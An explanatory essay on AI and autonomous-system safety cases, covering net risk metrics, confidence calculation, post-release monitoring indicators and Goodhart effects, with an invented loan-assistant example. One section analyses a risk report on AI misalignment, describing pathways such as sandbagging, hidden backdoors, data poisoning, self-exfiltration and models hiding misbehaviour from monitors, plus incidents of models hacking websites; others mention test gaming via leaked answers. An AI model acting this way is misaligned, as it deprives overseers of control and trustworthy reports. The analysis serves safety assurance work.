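Developers of self-driving cars often argue for release with one net figure, such as fewer deaths overall than human drivers cause. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, consider lower net risk necessary but not sufficient. They also want the cars to avoid negligent driving and avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people, and they want developers to follow industry safety standards, satisfy regulators on specific risks and address ethical concerns.

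One reason is that a total doesn't show who gets hurt. Deaths could halve while every remaining victim was a child getting on or off a school bus. Another is that courts judge each crash on its own facts. A driver who runs a red light while drunk and causes a crash can't escape guilt by pointing to 40 years of clean driving, and Koopman and Widen would hold a computer driver to the same standard.

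Koopman and Widen also warn of a "risk subsidy", in which the benefit of one safety feature hides the added danger of another feature. Say the average car on the road has 100 crashes over some distance. Automatic emergency braking would cut this to 70 in a new car, but switching on the computer driver raises it to 90. The maker can truthfully advertise 10% fewer crashes than average, although owners would be safer driving the same car themselves. Koopman and Widen cite a study of one real automation feature whose early adopters had an estimated 11% more crashes with it switched on than off.

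The choice of human baseline matters too. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times that on the safest. A comparison that ignores the type of road could make a mediocre car look excellent.

The opposing argument is that people also die while safer cars are delayed. Kalra and Groves argued in 2017 that society should allow self-driving cars once they are just 10% safer than human drivers. In a country with 40,000 road deaths a year, replacing every driver with such a car would save 4,000 lives a year. Separate minimums can keep these cars off the road. Koopman and Widen quote an example in which self-driving cars kill 1,000 fewer occupants and 100 more pedestrians. Rejecting the cars because of the pedestrian deaths would save the 100 pedestrians but let 1,000 occupants die. Minimums therefore involve trade-offs too, and calculating a net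 figure at least requires people to state them. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that their restrictions could reduce the total benefit.

Their objection is strongest when a simple change would remove the concentrated harm. Suppose a new version of the lender's assistant cuts serious errors from 96 to 50 a year, but 40 of the 50 affect the 400 applicants who work at one hospital, whose payslips have an unusual layout. One in ten of those applicants gets a wrong recommendation, even though the net figure has almost halved. The lender can have its own staff read those 400 applications and use the new version for everyone else. Without such a fix, the lender would have to decide whether 46 fewer errors a year justified the harm to the hospital workers, and the net figure would be relevant to that decision.

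### How doubts add up

Even if every indicator meets its minimum, the claims could still be false. Suppose the board thinks each of the four has a 5% chance of being false. The chance that at least one is false can't exceed the sum of those chances, so

P(all four true) ≥ 1 − (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 80%

The worst case occurs when no two claims are ever false together. If the claims are independent, the probability that all four are true is 0.95⁴, or 81.5%. It could be as high as 95% if a single cause would make all four false and nothing else could make any of them false. A board that wants 95% confidence that all four are true, without assuming how they are related, needs 98.75% confidence in each.

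Inferring the top claim from the four claims adds more doubt, because they may omit an important risk. If there is a 10% chance that they do, the guaranteed confidence falls from 80% to 70%. Confidence is lower still in cases with many claims. With 20 independent claims at 95% each, the chance that all are true is only 36%.

The lender can't take the 5% in this calculation from its 95% confidence bounds. Suppose half the assistants in a large pool of candidates are good, making 1 serious error in 10,000 applications, and the other half are bad, making just over 1 in 1,000. About 74% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones will get through 3,000 applications without an error, so about 94% of those that pass are good. If only 5% of the pool were good, that share would fall to 44%, even though the test result and the confidence bound would be the same.

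Four such bounds do give a weaker guarantee. If many lenders each calculated four 95% bounds, we would expect at least 80% of the lenders to have all four correct. To get a probability for a claim, the lender needs a prior, as in the conservative Bayesian method, and it will have to revise that probability once the assistant is in use.

### Calculating confidence in an argument

A Bayesian network is a diagram of statements in which arrows show how the truth of one affects the probability of another. Suppose the lender's performance and fairness claims both rest on results from past applications, and there is a 90% chance that next year's applications will resemble them. If they do, each claim has a 98% chance of being true, and if they don't, 68%. Each claim is therefore 95% likely overall. If the performance claim then proves false, the probability of the fairness claim falls to 79%, because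 the failure suggests that the new applications differ from the past ones.

A network can show that connection, which adding up doubts would not, but it needs many more inputs. A claim that depends on four yes-or-no statements needs 16 probabilities, one for each combination of answers, and most would probably be expert guesses.

Dempster-Shafer belief functions separate ignorance from doubt. A reviewer might assign 0.7 to a claim being true and 0.1 to its being false, leaving 0.2 uncommitted. The belief in the claim is then 0.7, and its plausibility, which includes the uncommitted part, is 0.9. A reviewer who knows nothing has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1. A probability of 0.5 could describe either this reviewer or one who has strong but evenly balanced evidence on both sides.

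The usual rule for combining sources assumes they are independent. If two reports each give a claim 0.7 support and leave 0.3 uncommitted, the rule gives the claim 1 − 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.91, support. If both rely on the same archive, the rule counts the same evidence twice.

The rule can also give strange results when sources conflict, as in this example adapted from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. One investigator is 99% sure that a wrong decision came from the filter and assigns 1% to a blurred scan. A second is 99% sure that it came from the lending rules and also assigns 1% to the scan. The rule discards the combinations that contradict each other, which leaves the scan as the cause with 100% certainty.

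In Assurance 2.0, case authors first try to make each step of the argument strong enough that the parent claim must be true if its sub-claims are, and they search for defeaters. They then weigh each piece of evidence by how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. An assistant with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 is about 15 times as likely to process 3,000 applications without an error as one at the limit of 1 in 1,000, so that result is strong evidence. A written procedure for loan officers' reviews would probably exist whether or not the officers caught mistakes, so it is weak evidence that they do. Case authors can add probabilities afterwards, and they must explain why any remaining doubts are acceptable.

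At NASA, Graydon and Holloway (2017) examined a dozen proposed methods for calculating confidence, most of them based on Bayesian networks or belief functions. The inventors had usually supported them with an example that gave a plausible answer, rather than an experiment or a comparison with past systems. Graydon and Holloway altered those examples and found that every method could produce an implausible answer. They concluded that the methods needed more validation before being used to decide whether to put a critical system into service.

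Calculating overall confidence as a simple average can hide a neglected hazard. If a team is 95% confident that it has controlled each of 20 hazards, and then learns that it did nothing about one that could kill someone, its average confidence falls only to about 90%.

Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, avoid this mistake by checking the logic before they calculate anything. An argument that neglects a hazard then fails, however high the other probabilities are. A defender of the older methods could also reply that a strange answer may come from a badly built model rather than from faulty mathematics, but that doesn't much help a safety team that can't tell which is the cause.

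*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* tried Assurance 2.0 on a case about hacking and found it hard to put numbers on confidence, although trying to do so could improve the case. The NASA study showed that these methods can fail, but not how often they do. To find out, someone would have to compare many calculated confidence levels with how the systems later performed.

### How Anthropic divided the risk of misalignment

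Anthropic's August 2026 risk report contains a real attempt to build one conclusion from many uncertain claims. It considers whether a model with powerful access inside an organisation could, on its own initiative, tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The argument covers Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2. It lists eight pathways by which such a model could contribute to catastrophe:

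1. holding back effort on safety research in general
2. sabotaging particular safety research
3. hiding backdoors in code to help future misaligned models
4. poisoning the training data of future models
5. copying itself outside the company and operating on its own
6. running without permission inside the company
7. undermining research at other AI developers
8. undermining decisions in major governments

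Anthropic then divides the total expected harm, after safeguards, into three parts:

total = harm through the eight pathways + harm through other pathways + harm from misalignment that someone engineered

The first two parts cover misalignment that arises without anyone intending it. Anthropic divides the first again. Misalignment is "known" if there is reason to think that it exists. Unknown misalignment is "pervasive" if it appears across a broad range of inputs, and "context-dependent" if it appears only under conditions so narrow that testing could miss it. For each type,

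harm = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × fraction that safeguards don't prevent

Five of Anthropic's eight claims concern these factors.

| Type of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm if it occurs | Fraction not prevented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | Not rated | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
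| Unknown and context-dependent | Low when combined with harm (Claim 4) | Combined with probability | Low (Claim 5) |

Claim 7 is that the eight pathways cover enough of the danger, and Claim 8 is that the risk from engineered misalignment is low. Claim 1 is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It supports many of the claims that rate factors, though it doesn't rate one itself.

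Mowshowitz calls these divisions accounting identities, which are true by definition, but nobody knows how to measure the factors. The addition still limits what Anthropic can conclude, because a total can't be smaller than any of its parts. Anthropic argued that its claims probably supported a rating of "very low" but chose "low" because of recent incidents. Mowshowitz points out that Claim 8 already sets the minimum at "low".

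Mowshowitz also rejects Claim 7. A developer that prepares for eight named dangers learns little about how it would cope with a ninth. The threat model focuses on intentional harm and excludes honest mistakes, yet he argues that most of the damage in recent incidents at OpenAI was incidental to other goals. Anthropic's formula has an equivalent of the lender's "anything else" category, but the evidence that this category is small consists largely of Anthropic's own attempt to imagine what might belong in it.

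### How much depends on Claim 1

Covert capabilities are abilities that would let a model deliberately get around the methods Anthropic uses to examine and control it. Anthropic has evidence that its models are poor at complex reasoning without writing it down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning, at disguising their actions, and at choosing rare moments to misbehave.

Claim 3 relies on this because Anthropic treats finding no severe misalignment in its tests, or in earlier models, as evidence that there is none. If a model could hide its misalignment, a clean result would be much weaker evidence.

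Claim 5 relies on it too. Anthropic argues that a model would have to try many times to cause most kinds of catastrophe, that monitors would cover many of those attempts, and that staff would notice at least one and respond. But a model that could tell which activity was unmonitored might make all its attempts there, and staff would never notice.

Anthropic acknowledges that a model with enough awareness of its situation could predict some of the gaps in its monitoring. When staff asked models to guess the most important weaknesses, the models didn't mention these gaps. The models may not know about the gaps, but a model with strong covert capabilities might also have deliberately left them out.

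Mowshowitz cites some direct evidence about whether staff would notice. In one evaluation, models had unintended open access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review, prompted by events at OpenAI. He also reports that a second stage of Anthropic's monitoring reduced false alarms about 185-fold but, in two cases, discarded most of the real detections.

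An invented example shows how much Claim 1 can affect the total. Suppose there is a 5% chance, before any tests, that a model is severely and pervasively misaligned, and the tests then find nothing.

| | Model can't hide misalignment | Model can hide it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that tests would detect misalignment | 98% | 10% |
| Probability of misalignment after clean tests | 0.1% | 4.5% |
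| Fraction of harm that safeguards don't prevent | 30% | 90% |
| Probability × fraction not prevented | 0.03% | 4.1% |

The risk is about 130 times as high if the model can hide its misalignment than if it can't. If the tests leave a 10% chance that it can, the overall risk is about 0.44%, and 93% of that comes from the possibility that Claim 1 is false.

Rating each factor separately would understate the risk. The average probability of misalignment is about 0.55%, and the average fraction not prevented is 36%. Multiplying these averages gives 0.2%, less than half the correct figure, because both factors are high in the same situation. Mowshowitz makes a similar objection to Claim 6. If pervasive misalignment exists and Anthropic doesn't know about it, detection has already failed, so the safeguards probably won't prevent much of the harm.

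Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. One limitation it lists is that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the argument for METR and describe their review as relatively lightweight.

A developer in this position would do well to focus on testing whether its models can hide what they are doing. In the invented example, halving the chance that Claim 1 is false would remove almost half of the remaining risk, while a perfect test for misalignment that models can't hide would remove only about 7%.

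## Keeping the case up to date after release

Suppose the board accepts the lender's case and the assistant goes into use. The tests behind the case were all run before release, on one version of the assistant and one collection of documents, but the claims are about applications that arrive afterwards. In 2015 Denney, Pai and Habli proposed "dynamic safety cases", in which confidence in each claim is continually updated using operating data, and the results can require changes to the argument or the system.

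### How a sound case lapses

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes, in a discussion of robots, that a claim about a deployed system "can lapse without an obvious failure". The lender's claims could lapse in several ways.

- **Inputs.** More applicants send photographs, which the assistant misreads more often than clean files.
- **Users.** The lender starts accepting self-employed applicants, who send invoices and tax returns instead of payslips.
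- **Model.** The supplier replaces or adjusts the model that the assistant runs on.
- **Attackers.** Someone publishes a text that gets past the filter, so attackers now do better than the lender's testers did.

A developer can also undermine its own case by improving its product. Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) because it lacked the necessary stealth and awareness of its situation. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) points out that some of the underlying abilities make a model more useful, so developers are working to increase them. The reviewers want such a case to state how long it is valid and what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

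### When the supplier changes the model

A supplier can change a model without changing its name. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine companies that sell access to their models. All nine offer dated or numbered versions, but only two publish a list showing which version each general name currently points to. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. None of the nine lets outsiders verify that the model answering their requests is the one described in the company's safety reports.

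One person did the scoring from public information, so the companies may keep better records internally. The missing check is technically possible, because the hosting company Replicate already identifies each deployment by a code computed from its contents.

The lender should ask for a fixed version, but that may not be enough. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) notes that suppliers may change the hardware, software or even the model behind a fixed name. Some changes are accidental. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic described three bugs that had degraded Claude Sonnet 4, including routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests.

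Customers can look for such changes themselves. Some suppliers disclose the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words, and *Log Probability Tracking* shows that these probabilities can reveal a single step of extra training. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats the problem as a statistical test, which can raise a false alarm or miss a real change. A correct detection shows only that the model has changed, so the lender still has to find out whether serious errors have become more common.

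Chishti and colleagues propose that customers write down how the model must behave, group their tests by type of risk, and hold back any update that fails in any group. In a small trial, they gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models, three to five times each. Database and login code stayed fairly stable between models, while structured data output varied more, a difference that an overall average could have hidden. One database function passed every test on one day and failed a test on the next. They suspect an unannounced change, but identical prompts also passed in some runs and failed in others, so the failure may have been due to chance.

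The lender could use the same method to hold back an update that the supplier announces. To detect unannounced updates, it could run the same 200 documents through the assistant every night and compare the extracted figures with those from earlier nights. Someone would need to reread the documents only if the figures started to differ more than usual.

### Events that should force a new test

Abraham and Bucknall would require a full re-evaluation when a model's abilities or refusals change by more than a set amount. If the model's answers to a fixed set of prompts drift, the supplier would update the documentation. If the supplier changes a component around the model, such as a filter or the standing instructions, it would log and disclose the change. Abraham and Bucknall give their thresholds only as illustrations.

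Besides disclosure, the lender needs to know which claims depend on each component, because a weaker filter could make its security claim false. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes ReASSURE, a method that traces which parts of a case are affected by an update or a persistent alert, and considers cost when deciding which evidence to renew first. The lender could start with a table of components and the claims that depend on them.

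| Event | Claims in doubt | What to test again |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A new model version, or signs of an unannounced one | All four | Reading of unseen documents, resistance to planted text, approvals by group, and logging |
| A new filter | Planted text, and reading errors if the filter removes genuine text | Old and new attacks, and a sample of ordinary documents |
| A new channel, document type or group of customers | All four | A sample from the new source |
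| A newly published attack | Planted text | The attack and reworded versions of it |
| A breached indicator | The claim it is attached to, and any that share its evidence | Whatever the investigation points to |
| Six months without any of these | All four | A fresh random sample |

The last row covers changes that nobody noticed. Stelling and colleagues criticised a framework in which a developer promised new assessments only when a model was first released or had meaningful new capabilities. They argue that by the time a developer notices a jump in capability, the jump may be too large for the existing safeguards.

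Each new result should carry a date and the version tested, so that a reviewer can compare it with the result for the previous version, as Lee and colleagues recommend.

### Attaching an indicator to a claim

A safety performance indicator (SPI) needs a threshold and a claim. The lender could attach two such indicators to its claim about reading errors.

| | Early warning | Count of harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
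| Metric | Share of applications with photographs, over four weeks | Serious errors found in a week |
| Threshold | 21% | 6 |
| What a breach suggests | The mix of documents has changed enough to push the error rate to its limit | The assistant is making more errors than the claim allows |
| Who acts first | The head of lending operations | The head of lending operations |
| First response | Have staff read the photographed documents | Have staff check every approval before the lender pays out |

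The share of applications that are photographs is easy to measure because it doesn't require checking whether the assistant read anything correctly. At the earlier error rates for clean files and photographs, the overall error rate reaches 1 in 1,000 when photographs make up just over 21% of applications. If the true share stays at 20%, a four-week figure will exceed 21% by chance only about 1% of the time.

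Under UL 4600, the safety standard for autonomous vehicles, a breached SPI means the claim is false. But the lender's claim is about a rate, and an assistant that meets the limit will sometimes make six errors in a week by chance. The lender could attach the weekly count to a narrower claim, that the error rate has not risen since the last test, and treat that claim as false until someone investigates. A count of 100 serious errors in a year would refute the main claim.

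Somebody must also have the authority to act. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in NIST workshops said it was often unclear what the plan was after a monitor detected an anomaly. The lender's head of operations should be able to restrict the assistant the same day without asking the board. The testing team then looks for the cause, the person responsible for the case revises it, and the board decides when to lift the restriction.

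### Where to set the alarm

The lender handles about 2,000 applications a week. At the limit of 1 in 1,000, it should expect two serious errors. If errors are independent, the number in a week follows a Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of each count when the average is known. For an average of λ, the chance of exactly k errors is

e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!

Adding up the chances for six or more gives the probability of an alarm.

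| Situation | Errors staff should expect to notice | Chance of an alarm that week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error rate at the limit, staff notice every error | 2 | 1.7% |
| Twice the limit, staff notice every error | 4 | 21% |
| Four times the limit, staff notice every error | 8 | 81% |
| Four times the limit, staff notice half | 4 | 21% |

An alarm set at six would therefore go off falsely about once every 60 weeks and would usually catch a fourfold rise within a week. If staff notice only half of the errors, a fourfold rise looks like a doubling, and the alarm misses it in almost four weeks out of five.

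Half could plausibly be missed, because nobody routinely reviews approvals. Rao and colleagues report that the correct answers needed to check a deployed system are often late, costly or unavailable. A workshop participant said that people tend to ignore automatic feedback surveys unless they are unhappy.

If the lender knows that staff notice about half of the errors, it can lower the alarm threshold to four noticed errors a week. False alarms then occur in 1.9% of weeks, and the chance of catching a fourfold rise in errors increases to 57%. But if staff start noticing a smaller share, perhaps because they are busy, the count of noticed errors falls and the assistant appears to improve. The lender should therefore keep planting known errors to measure that share.

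A random sample doesn't depend on what staff happen to notice, but it contains few errors. Rereading all 2,000 applications at 15 minutes each would take 500 hours a week. If the lender rereads 200 and raises an alarm at two or more errors, it will get false alarms in 1.8% of normal weeks. If the error rate rises fourfold, it will catch the rise in only 19% of weeks.

Counting errors over a longer period helps detect smaller rises. An alarm set at 15 errors in four weeks sounds falsely 1.7% of the time and catches a doubling 63% of the time. Four weekly alarms set at six errors would catch a doubling about as often, but with a 6.5% chance of at least one false alarm. The lender can use both, since the weekly alarm responds sooner to a large rise. The lender also has to adjust the alarm thresholds for the number of applications, because in a week with 4,000 applications, an alarm set at six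 errors would sound falsely 21% of the time.

### Indicators that check the indicators

A claim can be false even when none of the SPIs attached to it has been breached. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats the use of SPIs as an argument that needs its own evidence. Its top claim is that the SPIs keep a safety case valid throughout a product's life. That claim rests on three sub-claims: engineers have defined enough good SPIs, they collect and analyse breaches in time, and they respond adequately. For a fleet of cars, responses could range from lowering the speed to taking every car off the road.

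They then list 11 ways in which this argument could fail. For example, it may be impossible for any set of SPIs to cover a complex system in a changing world, or engineers may find the cause of a breach too late. They propose eight "meta-SPIs" to detect such failures by monitoring how well the SPIs work. The lender could adapt several of them.

| Warning sign | Example at the lender | What it suggests |
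| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm occurs and no lower-level SPI gave a warning | A borrower defaults on a loan granted on a misread income, in a month with no alarms | The lender needs more or better early indicators |
| New breaches arrive before staff have analysed the last one | Three alarms in three weeks, with the first investigation still open | Staff can't keep up, so the lender should restrict the assistant now |
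| Staff can't find the cause of a breach | Nobody can explain a week with nine errors | The saved records contain too little detail |
| The same SPI is breached again after a fix | Errors on two-sided scans return after a software change | The fix didn't work |
| Breaches continue after staff restrict the system | Errors stay high with all photographs sent to staff | The restriction is too weak, and the lender may have to switch the assistant off |

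The pattern makes it harder to treat a row of green indicators as proof of safety. However, the meta-SPI in the top row works only after harm has occurred, and only if someone connects the default with the misread payslip. Ratiu and colleagues call their set incomplete and had not yet tested it on a real system.

### Updating a risk estimate from operating counts

An SPI shows that something has crossed a threshold, but not how much the risk has changed. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, estimate that change for an invented example, an aircraft that steers itself along the ground using a camera and a neural network. One safeguard disengages the network if the aircraft strays too far from the centreline. The safeguard worked in 24 of 32 tests before release, so its estimated reliability is 75%.

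To move aircraft along the runway faster, the operator then lets them stray further before the safeguard acts. By the original requirement, it fails in four of the next ten operations. A simple Bayesian update adds the new counts to the old ones:

(24 + 6) ÷ (32 + 10) = 71.4%

Denney and Pai put this figure into a model of how accidents happen, along with a higher estimate of how often the runway markings are obscured. The probability that an aircraft runs off the side of the runway rises from 1.60 to 2.39 in 100,000, a factor of 1.49. It is still "low" on the usual risk matrix, which sorts risks into broad categories. If the operator also delays emergency braking, the probability rises to 15 times its original value and exceeds the approved level, perhaps before any aircraft has left the runway.

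Practical drift is the process in which people relax one safeguard after another to get more work done, and each time the lack of accidents reassures them. The risk ratio can show the trend even while the category stays the same.

But the counts in the example are too small to establish such a trend. The threshold allows at most two failures in ten operations. A safeguard that still worked 75% of the time would exceed that limit in 47% of ten-operation runs and fail four or more times in 22%. Denney and Pai's prototype passes only the average estimates through the accident model, so the final risk figure doesn't show this uncertainty.

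The example also counts every operation without a failure as a success for the safeguard. In a later step, the markings are obscured in only four of the ten operations. If the aircraft needed the safeguard only those four times, the safeguard failed every time. The lender would make the same mistake if it counted every application without planted text as a success for its filter.

### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

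Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, want confidence to respond much faster to bad news. Subjective Logic, like the belief functions in the previous section, keeps ignorance separate from doubt. It turns r favourable and s unfavourable observations into three numbers that add up to 1:

belief = r ÷ (r + s + W)

disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + W)

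uncertainty = W ÷ (r + s + W)

W is usually 2, so with no observations the uncertainty is 1, and it shrinks as observations accumulate.

Their example is software that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests before release, it detected 2,334 cones and missed 106. These counts give a belief of 0.9558, a disbelief of 0.0434 and an uncertainty of 0.0008 in the claim that the software performs well enough. They then add some uncertainty by hand, because having many test images doesn't show that the images were good.

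In a driving simulator, a monitor checks the software in windows of ten video frames. A frame violates the SPI if the software misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. If none of the ten frames violates the SPI, the window has a belief of 0.83 and an uncertainty of 0.17. If one does, the belief is 0.75 and the disbelief is 0.08.

To update the claim, the method adds the window's evidence to the existing evidence and then moves some belief to disbelief in proportion to the violations in the window. As an example, if we use the original cone counts without the added uncertainty and move a share of belief equal to the window's disbelief, a clean window raises belief by about 0.0002. A window with one bad frame cuts it from 0.956 to 0.876, and belief takes about 440 clean windows to recover. In the simulation, belief also dropped when the software missed several cones, probably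 because they hid one another, and then recovered slowly.

The method assumes that windows are independent, but a cone hidden in one window will often still be hidden in the next. In the illustration, five consecutive windows with one bad frame each would cut belief to about 0.62, even if the same cone caused all five. Herd and Heinemann leave this problem to future work.

The monitor can also overcount successes. It records a frame with no cones as a success, so a drive along an empty road raises confidence in cone detection. The monitor also needs the cones' true positions. The simulator supplies them, but without them a car on a real road can't count the cones it has missed.

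### Is it right to depart from Bayes?

An ordinary Bayesian update on the same counts would lower the estimated detection rate by only 0.02 percentage points after a window with one bad frame. Herd and Heinemann deliberately depart from this method, arguing that a violation may mean the claim no longer holds and calls for prompt action, while a period without violations is only weak evidence of safety.

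The lender's figures show how adding new counts to old ones can hide a rise in the error rate. Suppose the assistant made 50 serious errors in its first 100,000 applications, and its error rate then jumps to 0.2%, twice the limit. After four more weeks the combined rate is still only 0.06%. It takes 25 weeks to reach the limit, because the good first year outweighs the recent errors. Herd and colleagues accept a similar weakness in CUBICS, their method of estimating a failure rate for each situation. It uses Bayesian updating but never discounts old observations, so it can be overconfident after performance has drifted.

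That delay comes from assuming a constant error rate, which Bayesian updating doesn't require. The lender could start each week with a 1% probability that the average has jumped from two errors a week to eight. Six errors in a week would raise that probability to 9%, and eight would raise it to 62%. The estimate responds within a week, and the lender can weigh it against the downsides of switching the assistant off.

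A safety manager who read the belief figure as the probability that the software works well enough would be badly misled. In the cone example, if one frame in a hundred is bad, the penalties stay the same size while each clean window adds less and less belief. After 10,000 frames, belief in the claim is below 10%, although 99% of frames met the SPI.

The departure is therefore reasonable for an alarm but not for an estimate of risk. Herd and Heinemann suggest acting only when a drop in confidence persists for a set period, so that one hidden cone would not stop a fleet. For the lender, the weekly count serves the same purpose more simply. The lender should estimate the error rate separately, from recent random samples, and give little or no weight to results from earlier versions of the assistant.

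## How measures fail once they become targets

If the lender pays its developers a bonus for a low error count, or its board promises investors a certain accuracy, people start trying to improve the number as well as the assistant. A Goodhart effect occurs when efforts to improve a measure weaken its link to what it stands for.

Goodhart's law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s, central banks trying to control inflation set targets for the money supply. Each tended to pick the measure of money that had tracked incomes most steadily, but the relationship between the chosen measure and incomes then broke down the most. Goodhart told a conference in Sydney in 1975 that a stable statistical relationship "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he recalls the remark as a humorous throwaway line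 based on limited observation. Marilyn Strathern provided the better-known wording in 1997, that a measure which becomes a target "ceases to be a good measure".

The American social scientist Donald Campbell made a broader claim in the same decade. The more people use a social indicator to make decisions, he wrote, the more it comes under "corruption pressures" and the more apt it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples was a school programme in Texarkana that paid contractors according to pupils' test scores. The contractors taught the answers to the test, so the scores stopped measuring what pupils knew and the teaching got worse.

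### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes someone who can't observe a goal directly and so selects on a measure of it, for example by accepting any version of a system that scores above a threshold. The paper distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together, that can break the relationship between the measure and the goal.

The regressional mechanism can operate even when nobody behaves badly. A score reflects both ability and luck, so selecting the highest score also selects for luck. The winner's true ability is therefore lower on average than its score.

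The extremal mechanism appears when optimisation pushes a system beyond the range in which people checked the measure. Suppose the lender has found that, at removal rates up to 95%, filters that remove more planted text lead to fewer wrong decisions. Developers then tune a filter to remove 99.9%. The filter reaches that rate by deleting anything unusual, including genuine lines on payslips, so serious reading errors increase.

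A measure can also fail through the causal mechanism, in which someone changes the measure without affecting the goal. The lender counts blurred pages because they are hard to read. If staff install software that sharpens every upload before the blur check, the count drops, but the blurred pages are no easier to read.

In the adversarial mechanism, people with other goals do the optimising. When photographs exceed 21% of applications, the lender has staff read the photographed documents, which takes longer. Brokers who want quick approvals start saving photographs as PDFs, which the lender's system counts as clean files. If photographs really make up 25% of applications and brokers save a fifth of them as PDFs, the indicator stays at 20%. At the earlier error rates, the assistant would make 115 serious errors a year, above the limit of 100, but the indicator would not trigger the staff check.

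### The best of 20 versions

The regressional mechanism is the easiest to calculate. Suppose developers build 20 versions of the assistant, each of which reads 90% of items correctly, and test each version on 400 items. The standard error of each score is

√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 400) = 1.5 percentage points

If the scores are independent and roughly normal, the highest of 20 will be about 1.87 standard errors above the true value on average:

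90% + 1.87 × 1.5% ≈ 92.8%

The lender would announce a gain of almost three points and get an assistant no better than the other 19.

Repeating a test makes a pass mark even less reliable. An assistant whose serious error rate is exactly at the lender's limit has a 5% chance of handling 3,000 applications without a serious error. If staff repeat the test on 20 fresh samples and report only the best run, the chance that the reported run has no serious errors rises to 64%. The 20 runs together would contain about 60 serious errors in 60,000 applications, which would not support the claim.

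Versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the best score among them owes less to luck. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that picking the best of 27 related versions can inflate a result as much as picking the best of 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how alike the related versions are. If the lender's 20 scores had a correlation of 0.9, the best would average only 90.9%.

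But versions can be less alike than they seem. In one family of five that Yang and Chen studied, the correlation was 0.90 across individual questions, but only 0.46 between ranked scores when they resampled questions. The ranked score was the plain average of a large test and a small one, and most of its noise came from the small test. At a correlation of 0.46, the lender's best version would average 92.1%.

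*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional effects the easiest kind to beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct for them. Suppose the versions do differ, with true accuracies spread around 90% by a standard deviation of 1 point. The noise in each score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so the share of a version's lead that is real is

1² ÷ (1² + 1.5²) = 31%

A version that scores 93% is therefore probably about 90.9% accurate. The lender should still prefer it, but shouldn't advertise 93%.

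This correction assumes that very large errors in the score are rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors cause only a weak Goodhart effect, but that errors with a heavy enough tail can make the highest scores go with worse results. A leaked answer key can produce a very large error. If one version can read the correct figures in the test files' hidden properties, it will score 100% and be chosen, even if it reads only 80% of real documents correctly, fewer than any other version.

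### Staff who choose what to report

Selective reporting occurs on a large scale on leaderboards, the public tables that rank models by test score. Chatbot Arena shows visitors answers from two unnamed models and asks which is better. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could test many versions there in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to releasing Llama 4.

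To see how much this could help, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two versions of a larger model, both strong candidates for release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points or more, so the gap between the copies is ordinary noise. A company that can withdraw the lower score gets a better rank from that noise. However, a single pair of copies doesn't show how large the gain usually is. Some of the researchers also had a stake in the outcome because they had submitted their own models to the Arena.

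The top score on a benchmark can be inflated even if nobody hides anything, because ranking many noisy scores biases the highest one upward. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) examines SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks on which 173 models had results. Two models shared first place with 79.2%, which the paper estimates was 0.9 points too high. Seven of the 13 rises in the top score during 2025 were smaller than that. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. Keeping the questions private would not remove this bias.

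To check their estimates, Xu and colleagues repeatedly split each benchmark in half, ranked the models on one half and scored them on the other. The winner's first score was off by an average of 2.38 points, and their correction reduced this to 0.73. The lender could instead choose a version on 200 items and report its score on the other 200. That score would be free of selection bias, but its standard error would rise from 1.5 to 2.1 points.

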